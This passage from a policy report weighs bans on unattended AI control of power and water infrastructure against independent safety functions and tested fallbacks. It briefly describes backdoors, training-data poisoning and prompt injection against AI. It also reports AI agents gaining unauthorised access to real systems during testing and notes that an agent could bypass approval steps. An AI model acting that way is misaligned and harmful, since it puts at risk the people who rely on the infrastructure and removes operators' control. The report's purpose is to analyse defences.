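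Human approval could stop some of these failures. If operators catch 40% of wrong proposals, about eight of the 20 utilities would refuse a bad command that reached them all. But the operators would all see the same plausible proposal, so they might all make the same mistake. A safety function that uses different software and sensors is a more dependable barrier.

**Attackers can manipulate the AI.** Sharma and Pursiainen describe attacks in which someone corrupts the training data or hides a backdoor, so that the model works normally until a trigger activates the backdoor. CISA's guidance adds prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a language model malicious instructions, for example by hiding them in a document it reads. Such attacks could bypass safety measures.

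*Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) reports that a group responsible for the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid struck Poland in December 2025. Its targets included systems that manage renewable energy, which companies are now using AI to optimise. The threat is real, although Lee has a commercial interest in the subject because he runs Dragos, which sells security for operational technology.

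Attackers can do damage even when AI is not in control. In Ukraine, they opened breakers through ordinary software while operators watched. An attacker who can falsify an operator's screen may also get the operator to approve a dangerous command. A ban on AI control would remove one route of attack, but a safety function that accepts no commands over the network would also protect against the others.

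**AI agents may exceed their instructions.** Capable AI agents have acted outside their intended bounds even without an attacker, including by gaining unauthorised access to real systems during safety testing, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). This matters for infrastructure because power-system AI is moving from analysis towards agents that operate other software and coordinate tasks such as restoring power, according to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026).

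Requiring approval would help only if the agent could not bypass the approval step. Engineers therefore have to enforce the limits in equipment that the agent cannot change. If they can't do that, they should not connect the agent to a breaker.

**Some decisions need a person who can answer for them.** If a utility has to choose whose power to cut, residents should be able to ask a person to justify the choice. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that autonomous systems blur responsibility among designers, operators, owners and the system itself. If someone died because their ventilator lost power, the family could question a manager at a public hearing, but an AI could not take responsibility for the decision.

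Someone can be accountable for power cuts without approving each one. A city council could debate and vote on the order of cuts months in advance, and its members would be easier to hold to account than a manager with four minutes to decide. But the council can't know that a nursing home's generator will have failed that evening. A manager's approval is worth requiring when a shortage is forecast, because the manager then has time to find out about such cases.

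Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually replace workers, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber risks they still struggle to manage. They want protective measures in place before dependence on AI becomes too expensive to reverse.

A utility may lose the ability to return easily to manual operation without noticing. Suppose it has 12 people who can run its waterworks by hand, loses two a year and does not replace them. After four years, four are left, too few to cover one post around the clock. If training takes two years, the utility has to start training replacements by the end of the second year, when it still has eight trained people and no apparent problem.

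Lee adds that an AI supplier could disappear after a fall in the market, and asks whether its customers could still operate manually or with older systems. That is a good question for any utility to ask before signing a contract.

Either a ban or a requirement to keep a working fallback would prevent this dependence, but the fallback requirement would preserve more of the AI's benefits. Requiring human approval of the AI's decisions would not be enough, because an operator can approve chlorine doses for ten years without ever calculating one.

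### The case against prohibition

**People are sometimes too slow or make things worse.** No operator can make the battery's decision within three seconds. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that AI agents can act too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee, and that emergency stops and attempts to undo an agent's actions may not work. Supporters of a ban could use the same evidence, because if nobody can supervise or stop an agent, that may be a reason not to give it control. For a fast function, it is useful to compare AI with simple automation, which needs neither a person nor an AI.

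The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which used conventional automation rather than AI, shows how people can undermine a correct automatic response. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the reactor shut itself down and backup pumps started, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

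The operators had misleading readings, and the control room did not directly show some of the information they needed. Keeping people out might have prevented their mistake, but a better display might have done so too. The accident is therefore stronger evidence for giving supervisors better information than for removing them.

**A required overseer may give false assurance.** Green (2021) reviewed 41 policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, a rule that an organisation can satisfy by having someone click a button. Seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined it precisely. Green concludes that people usually can't provide the protection these policies promise. The policies can therefore make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable when officials should improve it or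 stop using it.

Most of Green's evidence comes from courts, policing and other public services. A judge making a decision cannot check whether a prediction about a defendant will come true, but a grid operator can phone a repair crew to ask where they are. Approval may therefore work better for some infrastructure decisions than for the ones Green studied.

Green also rejects simply letting algorithms run by themselves. Before using an algorithm, government agencies would have to show that it suits the decision and that any proposed human oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve its use. A well-tested algorithm could have most of the control over decisions that need little discretion. This applies to controlling the battery but not to choosing which districts lose power.

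A utility could meet Green's burden of proof by planting dangerous proposals and measuring how many its operators refuse. If they refuse too few, having someone on shift should not count as compliance. This test would greatly improve a ban, whether the ban requires human approval or a human supervisor.

**The overseer may take the blame for failures they could not prevent.** Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone" because the person nearest the automated system can shield the technology and the organisations behind it from blame, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

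News reports on the Three Mile Island accident focused on human error, and the operators did make serious mistakes, but they were working in conditions that other people had created. The filter that clogged had caused trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen to keep the reactor running. Workers had also been following instructions to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

A supervisor requirement could put a water operator in the same position. If a chlorine alarm sounds too late for the operator to act, the company can still truthfully say that a trained person was on duty with a working override. Chiodo and colleagues want the law to consider what an arrangement allows the person to do, and to avoid scapegoating. Under a ban, the company could be presumed responsible unless it shows that the operator had enough time, information and authority, which would make the blame fairer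 but would not make the water safer.

**A ban may block safer systems.** If an AI's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, a law written for the original system may still require the same reviews. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making the ban expire after three years unless they renew it. They would still have to decide what evidence would justify lifting it.

A good operating record is weak evidence about rare disasters, so a ban that lasts until AI is proven safe might never end, or might end on too little evidence after a few years without an accident. The safeguard version avoids much of this difficulty because engineers can test a simple safety function now, then replace the AI behind it as better models appear. They would have to check that the new AI did not trigger the safety function more often.

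**The line between AI and other automation is hard to draw.** The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications found that the original version of SB 1011 would have covered reclosers, gas valves, wildfire models and the standard control systems that utilities use to monitor their grids.

Lawmakers then narrowed the bill to AI models, defined as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Energy* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce argued that even this definition would probably cover power-station controls and outage-management systems that utilities have used for decades. The objection is self-interested but reasonable. Software that estimates a fault's location from voltage readings arguably makes inferences, even if it was never trained on data. Limiting the ban to systems that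 learn from data would help, although some older controllers also use data to tune themselves.

Organisations can also make the opposite mistake of deciding that the rules do not cover them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a survey in which all 198 state bodies that responded said they used no high-risk automated decision systems. The committee found this hard to reconcile with the growing use of AI in agencies that manage infrastructure. The survey's definition focused on decisions with legal or similar effects, such as access to housing, so some answers may have been correct.

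The safeguard version could avoid the definition problem by covering any main controller whose failure could cause serious harm, whether or not it uses AI. Protective relays would remain legal because they are safety functions, not main controllers. Utilities would have to check many older systems too, but a dangerous controller without a safety function or fallback deserves attention regardless of its software.

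### What operators, unions, industry and security agencies have said

The unions came closest to supporting a prohibition. Six labour organisations co-sponsored SB 1011, including three locals of the Utility Workers Union of America and a union of engineers and scientists. Besides its ban on independent action, the original bill required 180 days' notice before a system changed utility jobs, and restricted layoffs until a company had tried options such as redeployment. These provisions protect the unions' members, but they might also help utilities keep the people they would need if the AI failed.

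San Diego Gas & Electric and Southern California Gas initially opposed the bill "unless amended". They remained opposed after lawmakers replaced the ban with a plan for the state regulator to set standards, including requirements for human review. Opponents argued that the regulator was not equipped to oversee AI models and might obstruct useful ones. A group of public power utilities also objected that its members would have to write AI policies even if they used no AI.

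SB 833, which covered only state agencies, drew a milder reaction. Industry groups led by TechNet mainly objected to an incident-reporting requirement, and the Assembly committee thought that removing it had met their main concern. The campaign group Oakland Privacy supported human oversight because "trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure". That is a strong reason to test systems before use, but it doesn't show which oversight mode is safest.

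Security agencies have advised restraint without calling for a general ban. CISA states in its guidance that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology, partly because these models can produce made-up information. It also warns that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently, and advises owners to consider first whether an established technology would meet their needs. This advice supports keeping a language model away from the chlorine plant's emergency shutdown, but it doesn't rule out a small, specialised model that adjusts pumps within fixed limits.

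The security industry has focused on resilience. Lee wants companies to test AI as rigorously as other control systems, monitor it, and remain able to operate without it. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, draws on four discussions with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and cybersecurity. It makes 18 recommendations to the US government, including support for AI that defends operational technology against attacks. Security companies stand to benefit from such spending, but public agencies also advise keeping a fallback.

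### What each version would change

The table applies the three versions of the ban to the invented utility.

| Function | Approval version | Supervisor version | Safeguard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid balancing: releasing battery power | Prohibits AI control | Prohibits AI control, since nobody can take over in time | Allows AI with the separate trip and a tested backup rule |
| Water dosing: adjusting chlorine | Requires approval of every change | Allows AI if operators can detect and correct faults in time | Allows AI if a separate device prevents harmful doses and staff can dose without the AI |
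| Line restoration: closing a breaker | Changes nothing, because the utility already requires approval | Allows closing without approval only if an operator can stop an unsafe command in time | Allows closing without approval if a separate lock protects repair crews and staff can switch by hand |

For grid balancing, both the approval and supervisor versions of the ban would force the utility to replace the AI with its simple backup rule. Any loss from the ban would be the difference in performance between that rule and the AI, which the utility should measure before claiming that a ban would endanger the grid.

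Requiring operators to approve each decision would work poorly for water dosing. If the AI changed the dose every five minutes, operators would face 288 requests a day, most of them for harmless changes. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 9.6 hours. The utility might instead ask operators to approve a range of doses for each shift, but the AI would then make the individual decisions within that range. A law requiring approval would have to state whether this counted.

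The supervisor version would be more useful for chlorine because it would expose the weakness in the utility's alarm. If the two analysers drifted apart too slowly for operators to respond in time, the arrangement would be illegal until the utility improved its detection.

In the safeguard version, a device that only blocks high doses would not help if a faulty analyser made the AI add too little chlorine. The device would also have to enforce a minimum dose, adjusted for water flow and based on sensors that the AI does not use.

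Approval matters most when restoring power to a line, because an electrocution cannot be undone. If an operator supervised restoration instead of approving it, they would need a reliable delay before each closing, long enough to call the crew. Requiring approval would be simpler and safer. The safeguard version would accept a lock in place of approval, but a crew that forgot to use the lock would have no protection, so the utility should keep both the lock and the phone call.

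No single version is right for all three functions. Lawmakers could apply the safeguard version to every high-consequence function and also require human approval for a short list of actions. An action would belong on that list if a mistake could kill someone, waiting was fairly safe, and a person could check a decisive fact without relying on the AI. Closing a breaker where a crew might be working meets those conditions, while releasing battery power does not.

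A narrower ban would prohibit AI control that lacks either an independent safety function or a tested fallback, but allow some functions to run without a person. The arguments and evidence support this better than a ban on all unattended AI. It would still depend on inspectors visiting the plant and asking the people on shift to switch the AI off and keep the water running.
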